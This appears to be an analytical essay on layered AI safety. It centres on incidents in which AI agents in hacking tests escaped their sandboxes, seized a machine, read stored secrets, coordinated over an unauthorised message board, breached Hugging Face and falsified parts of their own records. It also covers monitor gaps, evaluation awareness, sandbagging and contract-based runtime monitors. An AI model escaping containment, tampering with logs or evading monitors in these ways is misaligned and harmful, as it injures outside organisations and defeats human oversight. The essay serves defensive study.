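The alert that ended the episode came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems by accounts associated with the store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took full control of an underlying machine. One agent also solved its task in the intended way three minutes before the shutdown began.

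OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* put the delay since the intrusion at roughly ten days, citing the Wall Street Journal.

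### What training contributed

The agents' persistence came partly from training, and some of their methods probably did too. In its review of past training runs, OpenAI found that models had learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website that offered no way to set the time. It explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Another agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs against it, but it found a way to read the program and copied it. Both agents were rewarded. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

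Communication developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to using unofficial channels. During the run OpenAI measured, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

The July repair looks weaker still because the research model had already trained while an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available. Cleaning the store removed the messages and the known flaw, but not what the model had learned from the weakness in the sandbox. Agents running on that model started the new board on 8 July. Safety training relied on the training environment not to reward escapes, and OpenAI says that at its scale it can't easily ensure that every task is solvable in the intended way.

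Impossible tasks did much of the rest. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups shows how strong the effect was:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Agents that reasoned longer were also more likely to join the board.

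An unsolved task may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, which would be at least 269, can't be completed by exploiting the intended flaw. If that estimate is right, some of the recorded correct answers must have come by another route, and the score OpenAI wanted to measure was already unreliable.

The evidence that training caused the behaviour is suggestive. OpenAI has shown that probing increased during training and earned rewards, but it has not published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the question. The figures on unsolved tasks are more persuasive, because all the agents had the same store and network, yet their tasks still made a very large difference. OpenAI now refers to "difficult tasks without a safe exit", and this is consistent with Anthropic's replays,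 in which permission to give up ended the search for a missing target.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and the contents of the main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit.

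OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms, and it limited direct quotation of the models' reasoning to thirty excerpts. The investigators couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down. They say that apart from the omissions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders influenced some of their editorial judgements, though they stand by their findings.

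After the second visit, the investigators suspected that their roughly 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%. On the third visit, they received a larger set that covered a little over 90%. It also showed that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which the investigators would have missed if the work had ended after the two days on site that OpenAI first planned.

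Three people had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that they noticed only later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's disguised code change at Hugging Face was malicious. The message counts are probably sound, because they come largely from simple text searches. The number of attackers and the accounts of motive depend more on the model's judgement.

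Critics have mostly blamed OpenAI for these limits. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators but objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates air crashes in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of its employees' reasoning. Forlini noted that the report also leaves out the prompt.

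The complaint about employees matters most for anyone studying how warnings get lost. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier published a list of what a proper investigation should establish, including which safeguards were active. But the agreed questions concerned only the agents. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what in May, June and early July comes entirely from OpenAI. Much of it is embarrassing to the company, which is a reason to believe it, but the omissions can't be checked. Legal inquiries may eventually reveal what is missing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

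### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI bases all its claims about what its safeguards would have done on replays or re-creations of an incident it already understood, and it describes some of the results as preliminary.

OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the models' output in these tests as unsafe, which is very likely true. Wijk and colleagues also thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though they didn't test this. But like Anthropic's classifiers, these classifiers would probably have reacted to the assigned hacking whether or not the agent tried to leave the sandbox. The result therefore doesn't show that they can distinguish an escape from an assigned exercise, which a developer needs them to do if it wants to keep testing.

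OpenAI's second claim is more useful. The company built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task, and says the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's commercial products. Instructions to stay within bounds don't forbid the assigned hacking, so OpenAI might be able to keep them in place during capability tests. It has not published how they affect ExploitGym scores.

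A hundredfold reduction may still be too small for a test of this size. It would leave seven of the 700 attackers. A single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and the first way into the servers on 11 July, so seven could be enough. But most agents joined because others were already there, and with so few the message board might never have become useful. Testing agents one at a time can't show whether seven would be enough.

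The third claim concerns the automatic reviewer, which flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded runs. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, the exact share flagged or the rate of false alarms. The reviewer examines only commands that need special permission, so it might never have seen the earliest messages, which agents wrote with ordinary access to the store. The investigators' trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is another reason for caution, because a reviewing model that is biased toward the agent will approve actions it should block.

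OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and the investigators found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. A page a day ahead would have protected Hugging Face, but it might have been too late for the first outside victim. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. A page exactly 24 hours earlier would have come two days after agents reached the internet and 20 hours after they began running code in the Modal customer's application.

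OpenAI also says that it improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour after the incident, so replaying the same incident is a weak test of the monitor. The investigators' experience suggests that a monitor might miss unfamiliar behaviour. Their first search for deception, in a small sample of transcripts, missed the falsified records entirely. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements conflict unless the monitors use a different log.

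The monitor's false alarm rate is also missing. OpenAI's reviews cover millions of runs. If a monitor wrongly paged staff for one run in 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 false pages, and people who receive many false pages learn to explain them away. Staff already had a correct alert on 27 June, fourteen days before the breach, and let the run continue. A page a day ahead would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. Under a new OpenAI rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may therefore matter more than the monitor itself.

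## Reading system cards for what each layer leaves to the others

Investigators found the false assumptions behind these incidents only after the harm. A reader can look for similar assumptions earlier, in the documents developers publish about their models. The main document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the remaining danger is acceptable. Launch posts, product pages and lists of corrections can matter just as much, because they often contain the exceptions.

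Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that, despite their different names, are built on the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards and is mainly for organisations vetted by Anthropic. A test of the model without safeguards therefore applies to both products, but a test of Fable with its safeguards on reveals little about Mythos.

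It helps to ask the same four questions about every developer. What does the threat model leave out? Which safeguards protect public use but not other settings? Which conclusions depend on another layer working? Who is responsible if that layer fails?

### What the threat model leaves out

A threat model states which actors, abilities and routes to harm a safeguard has to withstand. Another layer has to handle anything the threat model omits, but that layer may not exist.

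Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 restated the report's conclusion that the risk of "catastrophic harm from misalignment" is low. That rating doesn't cover less severe harm. Claude's intrusions into three organisations were serious for those organisations but nowhere near catastrophic, and similar incidents could happen every month even if the rating is correct, so a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its customer database needs other evidence.

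On page 69, Anthropic discusses further matters outside the chapter's scope, which are worth reading before the overall assessment two pages later. It also argues separately that its "threat modeling is sufficient". All the other claims depend on this one, because none of them covers a route to harm that Anthropic hasn't thought of.

The chapter's claims about mitigation distinguish internal usage from external usage. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened during testing on an outside supplier's machines with the classifiers off, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. The company had spent the spring tightening its security, moving about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic later wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations", especially third-party ones.

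OpenAI's rating of its GPT-6 Astra model has a different kind of exclusion because it leaves open who controls the model's tools and access. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dealing with dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, provided it has the right tools and access. The agents that reached Hugging Face got much of their tooling and access from OpenAI's own package store.

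### Where each safeguard applies

Developers usually describe the safeguards that apply to public use of a model. The same model also runs inside the company, in training, in tests and at trusted partners, and each of these settings can have different layers.

Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research tasks. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, which answers the user (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Readers can easily miss this handoff. Because the classifier passes the request on instead of ending the conversation, the arrangement is only as safe as the older model's answer.

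In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust. That may be true, but a fall in blocks can mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and a reader can't tell which from the count alone. To tell, the reader needs the share of harmful requests that each version missed when tested on the same set.

For Mythos 5.2, vetting partly replaces the classifiers. But large business customers who haven't been vetted through the cybersecurity programme can still use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. For them, the limits built into the product have to provide the protection that vetting otherwise would.

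Another exception in the data rules applies to some cybersecurity customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, states that Mythos conversations are kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Eligible cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic retains nothing can keep it until Anthropic's planned system for monitoring conversations stored on customers' own machines is ready. Anthropic may therefore have no conversations to review afterwards from some of the customers with the loosest classifiers. Vetting or real-time checks may cover this possible gap, but anyone assessing the monitoring layer should ask how many customers have the exception and what protects against misuse of their accounts.

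In descriptions of internal use, small qualifying words can point to gaps in protection. At the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most" other forms of internal agent use. It was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests this could still happen.

Safeguards also change between settings. For its internal hacking tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a modified version for training, because a model in training might learn to evade a monitor that affects its rewards. So evidence that the first classifier works is only partial evidence that the modified version does. Some high-risk training environments were still paused at the end of August, pending manual review or an updated classifier.

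By then, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tested its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules on isolation and monitoring. Customers using Fable didn't need these rules because they had the classifiers. But some partners used Mythos 5, which ran without cyber safeguards, for purposes other than testing, and Anthropic was still writing rules for them.

### Which conclusions depend on another layer

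Reassuring statements often depend on conditions that are easy to miss. In its later analysis of the July incidents, Anthropic judged the behaviour unlikely to arise "in ordinary use", where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. If it did arise, the safeguards on the company's public products would add a layer of protection that the tests had lacked. Both points are reasonable arguments for selling the product, but they don't help decide whether to run the next hacking test, in which someone does instruct Claude to attack and those safeguards are off.

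OpenAI made a similar argument before releasing Astra, writing that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That claim is also about safeguards that were not in place during the incident.

The Opus 5.5 card shows a less obvious dependence between the model and its classifiers. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, which leaves more for the classifiers to catch. According to the card, the cyber classifiers have a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while Anthropic works on reducing false alarms. When Anthropic narrows that margin, the model's weaker refusals will matter more. Someone needs to check the refusals and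 the classifiers together before the change, and different teams may well be responsible for them.

Corrections are worth reading early. In April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system, which is a large difference for anyone relying on the monitor. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added to the change log that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

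The table gives one answer to each of the four questions for each company.

| Question | Developer | Answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the threat model leave out? | Anthropic | Harm short of catastrophe, and further matters outside the chapter's scope | Anthropic, Risk Report, section 2.17, p. 69 |
| | OpenAI | Who controls the tools and access that the "Critical" rating takes for granted | Campus Technology, on the Preparedness Framework rating |
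| Which safeguards differ between public use and other settings? | Anthropic | Mythos has looser cyber and biology safeguards than Fable | Anthropic, launch post, introduction |
| | OpenAI | Testers get advanced cyber abilities first, followed by a defensive access programme, Daybreak Blue | OpenAI, post before Astra's release |
| Which conclusion depends on another layer? | Anthropic | Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated" | Anthropic, Risk Report, section 2.11, p. 53 |
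| | OpenAI | Production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, post before Astra's release |
| Who is the owner? | Anthropic | Partners verify and monitor their own test environments, with no person or role named | Anthropic, August post, "Best practices for external partners" |
| | OpenAI | On-call staff can end an experiment | OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident |

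The answers about owners are the weakest. Authority to end an experiment is valuable, but it is used after something has gone wrong and doesn't make anyone responsible for checking beforehand that the sandbox is sealed. Anthropic's rules do require that check, but they assign it to "evaluation partners", which are organisations, and an urgent alert needs a specific person to respond.

### Taking a "low risk" rating apart

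In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this part of the system card, section 2.4, as a "delta", an update to an existing assessment. The full argument is in the August Risk Report, which deals mainly with Mythos 5 and another model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. To test the rating, a reader therefore has to start with the August report and check whether each part of it still holds for Mythos 5.2.

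The argument has three main supports:

- **Limited ability to hide.** Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing (Claim 1).
- **Acceptable behaviour.** The expected harm from known misalignment is low, and severe hidden misalignment is either very unlikely or unlikely to do much harm (Claims 2 to 4).
- **Containment and monitoring.** If a model does try something catastrophic, other safeguards will probably stop it (Claims 5 and 6).

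When containment and monitoring are absent, as they largely were in the Claude incidents, safety depends on how the model behaves. Anthropic tested this with a deliberately weakened sandbox that gave models an opportunity to use credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is about a thirteenfold improvement in the safety-training layer, though Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%.

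A rate of 3.1% is still high for a last line of defence. AISI ran Mythos 5 through its hacking exercise 43 times. If each of 43 runs had an independent 3.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.969⁴³ ≈ 74%

Over 1,000 runs, the expected number would be 31. Real runs may be safer, because Anthropic built these scenarios to offer a way out, and using a stray credential is less serious than breaking into a company. But developers run hacking tests many thousands of times, so even a small rate per run can produce many incidents.

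If the model's behaviour can't be relied on, containment and monitoring have to stop the harm. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" when the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" when it is hidden and present in nearly everything the model does. The monitors also warrant caution. In the replays of the July incidents, an offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. A reader of the Mythos 5.2 card should want to know whether anyone has repeated that measurement.

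It is worse if the assumption about hiding is wrong, because that weakens the other two supports as well. A model that can act covertly can evade the monitors and look well behaved in the tests. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the chapter's limitations, on page 67.

In the third claim, Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" for four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately corrupted training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of how they behave. Each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they are independent. If the behavioural tests were misleading for earlier models too, the first and last reasons share a weakness and together provide less evidence than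 they seem to.

Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but complains that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". That seems a little harsh for this chapter, which separates its claims well enough for an outsider to remove one and see which conclusions no longer hold. The rating is believable for catastrophe in settings where all three supports are present. It is much less reassuring about a partner running Mythos with the classifiers off in a sandbox that nobody has checked.

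### When the model suspects a test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and the newest models often suspect they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* defines the term as the ability to detect a test and describes two ways models may exploit it. A model may underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may act safer and more cooperative than it is.

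Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. Anthropic's headline figure of 43% is the share of conversations where it had, which is a narrower measure than how often the model suspected a test. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

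Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Take the worst case, in which a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Its observed rate of misbehaviour then comes entirely from the cases in which it has no suspicion, so the rate in those cases is:

observed rate ÷ (1 − share of cases with suspicion)

With an observed rate of 3.1% and suspicion in 43% of cases, the result is 5.4%, which wouldn't change much. With suspicion in 90% of cases, the result would be 31%. Neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 90% is only an illustration and the 43% doesn't come from the sandbox test. But the published figures don't rule out a large difference between tests and real use.

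The error could also go the other way, because a model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real will look worse in tests than in ordinary use. Such a model will also be dangerous whenever ordinary use looks like a test. In July, Mythos 5 did harm partly because it had decided that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, addresses both problems by asking Claude to act as if the consequences may be real. If Claude did so reliably, suspecting a test would have little effect on its behavior.

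Until then, test awareness is a shared assumption of almost the whole stack, because each layer has a justification based partly on how models behave in tests:

- **Safety training.** The evidence that it worked is mostly good behaviour in tests.
- **Sandboxes.** Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test try to escape before an evaluation begins. If the model holds back, the sandbox looks stronger than it is.
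- **Classifiers and monitors.** Developers measure them on examples of bad behaviour, many of which come from tests. They may miss behaviour that appears only in real use.
- **Decisions about safeguards.** A developer decides how much protection a model needs by measuring its abilities. A model that sandbags could end up with too little.

Adding another layer doesn't fix this if the only evidence that the new layer works comes from the same kind of test. Network isolation is a partial exception, because an engineer can check it directly and the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets the situation.

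Developers can reduce the problem by drawing test material from real use, which is harder for a model to recognise as a test. OpenAI used difficult requests from production when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test, then see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that the evaluation of Mythos Preview used this kind of steering. It argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do the same, and that without it governments may struggle to verify developers' safety claims.

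Whether a test reveals differences between models can also depend on the situation it starts from. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged research unprompted. It then placed models in situations where sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

### What developers could disclose safely

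Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Someone who knows a classifier's exact threshold or a monitor's instructions can practise getting around them. Future models may also learn from published material, so a detailed description of a test could help them recognise it. Anthropic explains its approach to redactions on page 15 of the Risk Report.

But most of what a reader needs to find a gap between layers is much less sensitive. For each setting, a developer could publish which layers were on, which role was responsible for checking them, and when someone last checked. It could also publish the number of cases behind each miss rate, and whether the test covered the whole monitoring system or one component. An attacker gains very little from learning that a security lead confirmed on a certain date that a sandbox had no internet access. Having to publish that confirmation might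 have exposed the disagreement between Anthropic and Irregular about whether the connection was supposed to be open.

A few facts fall in between. A thief looking for an account to steal could use the names of the customers whose Mythos conversations Anthropic doesn't retain, but not the number of such customers.

When details really are too dangerous to publish, an outside reviewer can see them in confidence and publish a judgement. METR's October review of the Risk Report's misalignment chapter was a limited review of this kind, because the reviewers worked only from the document. A stronger review would let them choose a safeguard, see the unredacted evidence for it, and report whether that evidence came from the setting where the developer relies on the safeguard.

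## Writing down each layer's assumptions and guarantees

Anyone reading a system card has to work out what each layer leaves to the others. The developer can record this directly in an assumption register, a table with a row for every assumption in the safety stack. The people who build and run a layer fill in its rows by answering seven questions:

1. Which layer is it? If two teams or companies run parts of it, each part needs its own rows.
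2. What are its inputs? The answer should include everything that can reach the layer, such as web pages and command output, and not just what its designers had in mind.
3. What does it guarantee? The answer has to be something a test could disprove. "The sandbox is secure" is too vague. "No process in the sandbox can connect to an address outside this list" is specific enough.
4. What does it assume? One way to find out is to imagine that the guarantee has failed although the layer worked exactly as built, and to ask what could have gone wrong. Each answer gets its own row.
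5. Who guarantees the assumption? This can be another layer, a person or an organisation.
6. How does someone check it, and when did they last do so?
7. What happens when it turns out to be false? The system might stop, fall back to a safer mode or page someone.

If nobody can answer the fifth question, the row is a gap between layers. Naming a person or organization is enough only if they have agreed to the wording. Before the Claude incidents, Anthropic could have written "Irregular" beside the assumption that the test machines were offline, while Irregular might have described the same machines differently. In other safety-critical industries, suppliers and customers settle such points in written agreements.

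The date in the sixth answer matters too, because someone who saw an old date beside AISI's decision to allow open internet access might have reconsidered that decision for Mythos 5.

### When two contracts connect

Engineers who design systems from separately built parts write an assumption and a guarantee as a pair, (A, G), which they call an assume-guarantee contract. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the standard definition. If M is the set of everything a component can do, the component meets its contract when

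M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

In words, whatever the component does, either the guarantee holds or the assumption was false.

Two contracts connect when the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next:

G₁ ⇒ A₂

A₂ must cover every situation that G₁ allows, though G₁ may be stronger than necessary. For example, somebody who switches off the classifiers needs to know that no traffic from the sandbox reaches other companies. A guarantee that no traffic leaves the sandbox implies this. Guaranteeing only that no traffic reaches a list of forbidden addresses isn't enough, because the list may be incomplete.

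Guarantees and assumptions that sound alike are easy to confuse. OpenAI's package store guaranteed that agents could get packages, but the network boundary relied on the assumption that they could get nothing else. Writing the two statements side by side makes it clear that the guarantee doesn't support the assumption.

The definition also explains why a conditional guarantee gives no protection once its assumption is false. A contract is broken only if A is true and G is false, so if A is false, the component meets its contract whatever happens. Suppose a team had written "running without classifiers is safe if the sandbox is sealed". Because the sandbox wasn't sealed, that statement would have remained vacuously true even while Claude was inside three real organisations. The failure can also spread to the next layer if that layer relied on the guarantee.

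### The three-layer proposal

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes building agent safety from such contracts. Its example is a care-home robot controlled by a language model. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents and bring them water if they need it, without disturbing anyone's rest.

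The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours or takes a running camera through a bathroom. The operational layer then checks whether the robot is permitted to act under current conditions. A clinical procedure is in progress in one room, so the layer removes that visit. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, holding it still when a resident steps into the corridor and limiting the force of its arm.

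Each layer assumes what the layer above it guarantees. The operational layer assumes that the plan contains only authorised rooms, which the user layer guarantees. The functional layer assumes that the robot is in permitted conditions and under a speed limit, which the operational layer guarantees. Reports also go back up the layers. When rearranged furniture blocks the way in the third room, the functional layer reports it and the robot gets a revised plan.

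Besides its contract, every layer in the proposal has a monitor, a guardrail and a fallback. These correspond closely to the register, since the monitor supplies the check, the guardrail enforces the guarantee, and the fallback defines what happens on failure. The proposal has no equivalent of the register's owner, so it can show that two contracts connect but not who is responsible for keeping them connected.

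Bensalem and colleagues argue that fewer than three layers can't work. Permission can be settled before the robot acts, but the state of the world can be checked only once the robot's sensors have observed it, and safe movement can be checked only during the movement. A single check would have to rely on guesses about facts that don't exist yet. This argument is persuasive about timing but less so about the number three. They count any single component that makes the checks in sequence as three layers, so their claim is close to true by definition. A coding agent also has no arm to control, and its stages may divide differently. The useful rule for a register is to check each assumption when the relevant facts become available, so inspecting a sandbox's settings a week before the test is too early.

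The proposal covers one agent at a time. It suggests that a group of agents would need a further layer to trace each message back to a person with authority to give the instruction. OpenAI's agents, which assigned one another work on a message board, had no such layer.

### A floor under the whole chain

Few real guarantees hold every time, so a contract can include the probability that its guarantee holds. Suppose three layers have guarantees that hold in 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 of tasks. They fail in 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 of tasks. The share of tasks in which at least one fails can't be larger than the sum of these, 0.06, so all three hold with probability at least

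0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94

This is true however the failures depend on one another. The worst case is exactly 0.94, when no two layers fail on the same task. If the failures were independent, the answer would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 0.97, the figure for the weakest layer. Assuming independence would add only about 0.001 here, so there is little reason to risk it.

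The calculation applies to a chain in which every guarantee has to hold. Harm gets past backup layers only if all of them miss it, so overlapping failures make that more likely.

With a floor of 0.94, at least one guarantee could still fail in up to 60,000 of a million tasks. Strengthening the good layers doesn't make up for a bad one. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a floor of 0.77. If the middle layer drops to 0.75, the floor falls to 0.62, and improving both of the others to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

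They also offer a second, tighter floor, which adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together. This floor is wrong because it counts the cases in which all three layers fail together one time too many, which makes it a ceiling. In their own example it comes to 0.830, which is higher than the exact probability of 0.826. The simple sum doesn't have this problem.

The three probabilities also have to describe real use. If they come from tests in which someone made sure the first layer's assumption was true, 0.94 applies only to tasks where that assumption holds. If it holds in nine tasks out of ten, the floor for all tasks is 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85. If nobody guarantees the assumption, there is no figure to multiply by, and the floor could be zero. The floor was zero for the Claude test runs with an open connection, because the assumption that the machine was offline was false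 in every run.

Good figures are hard to get because each step an agent takes depends on its earlier steps, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply, and because a new model requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their bounds are a target for certification and not yet reliable certificates. They also suggest contracts that weaken gradually as an assumption becomes less true. This requires measuring how far an assumption has been violated, which is easy for speed or distance, but nobody yet has a way to do it for the meaning of a sentence.

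### Checking contracts while an agent works

Software can enforce some contracts automatically. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues presented ContrAgent, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call before the tool runs. A contract might require approval before any refund and set a limit of $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The monitor tracks the session's history, so it can enforce rules about order and totals, which it couldn't do by checking each call in isolation.

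A language model can help draft the contracts from a policy document, and people review the drafts. No model takes part in checking actions against the contracts, so the same sequence of actions always gets the same verdict.

ContrAgent separates what the agent controls, such as its calls, from what its environment controls, such as tool results and permissions, so it can report whether a guarantee was violated or an assumption failed. It also blocks any event that would make an assumption permanently false, because the contract would then be satisfied whatever the agent did.

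The main experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each of seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Company policy permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
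| Procedure written in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most legitimate work. With a weaker agent, the prompt's safety score fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. This is an advantage for a register, because a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's model still holds when the model changes.

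The results on prompt injection are good but need more caution. On recorded attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, ContrAgent cut the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o under the main attack, it cut the rate from 47.7% to 11.1% and barely affected ordinary tasks. A classifier cut that rate further, to 7.95%, but the agent then completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71.8% under ContrAgent. However, ContrAgent got its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a real company would not have. A version that had learned from the attacks did better still, but it was tested on the same attacks.

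Two further tests used recordings. On 571 records of agent behaviour, ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but it broke a rule on every one of those tasks. Much of this was due to one minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it succeeded in all four attempts with no violations on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three fields.

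ContrAgent caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe SOPBench sessions. Giving it perfect knowledge of the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. The ContrAgent paper attributes the remaining quarter to rules that nobody had written. This is the most useful finding for anyone compiling a register, because an incomplete register probably fails in the same way.

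ContrAgent itself depends on an assumption that no layer guarantees, which is that the surrounding software reports the agent's actions faithfully. The paper leaves the protection of those reports out of scope. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records, so something in the stack needs to guarantee that the reports are accurate. None of the paper's four experiments measures how well the monitor detects false assumptions. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the paper's three authors work.

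### A register for an office assistant

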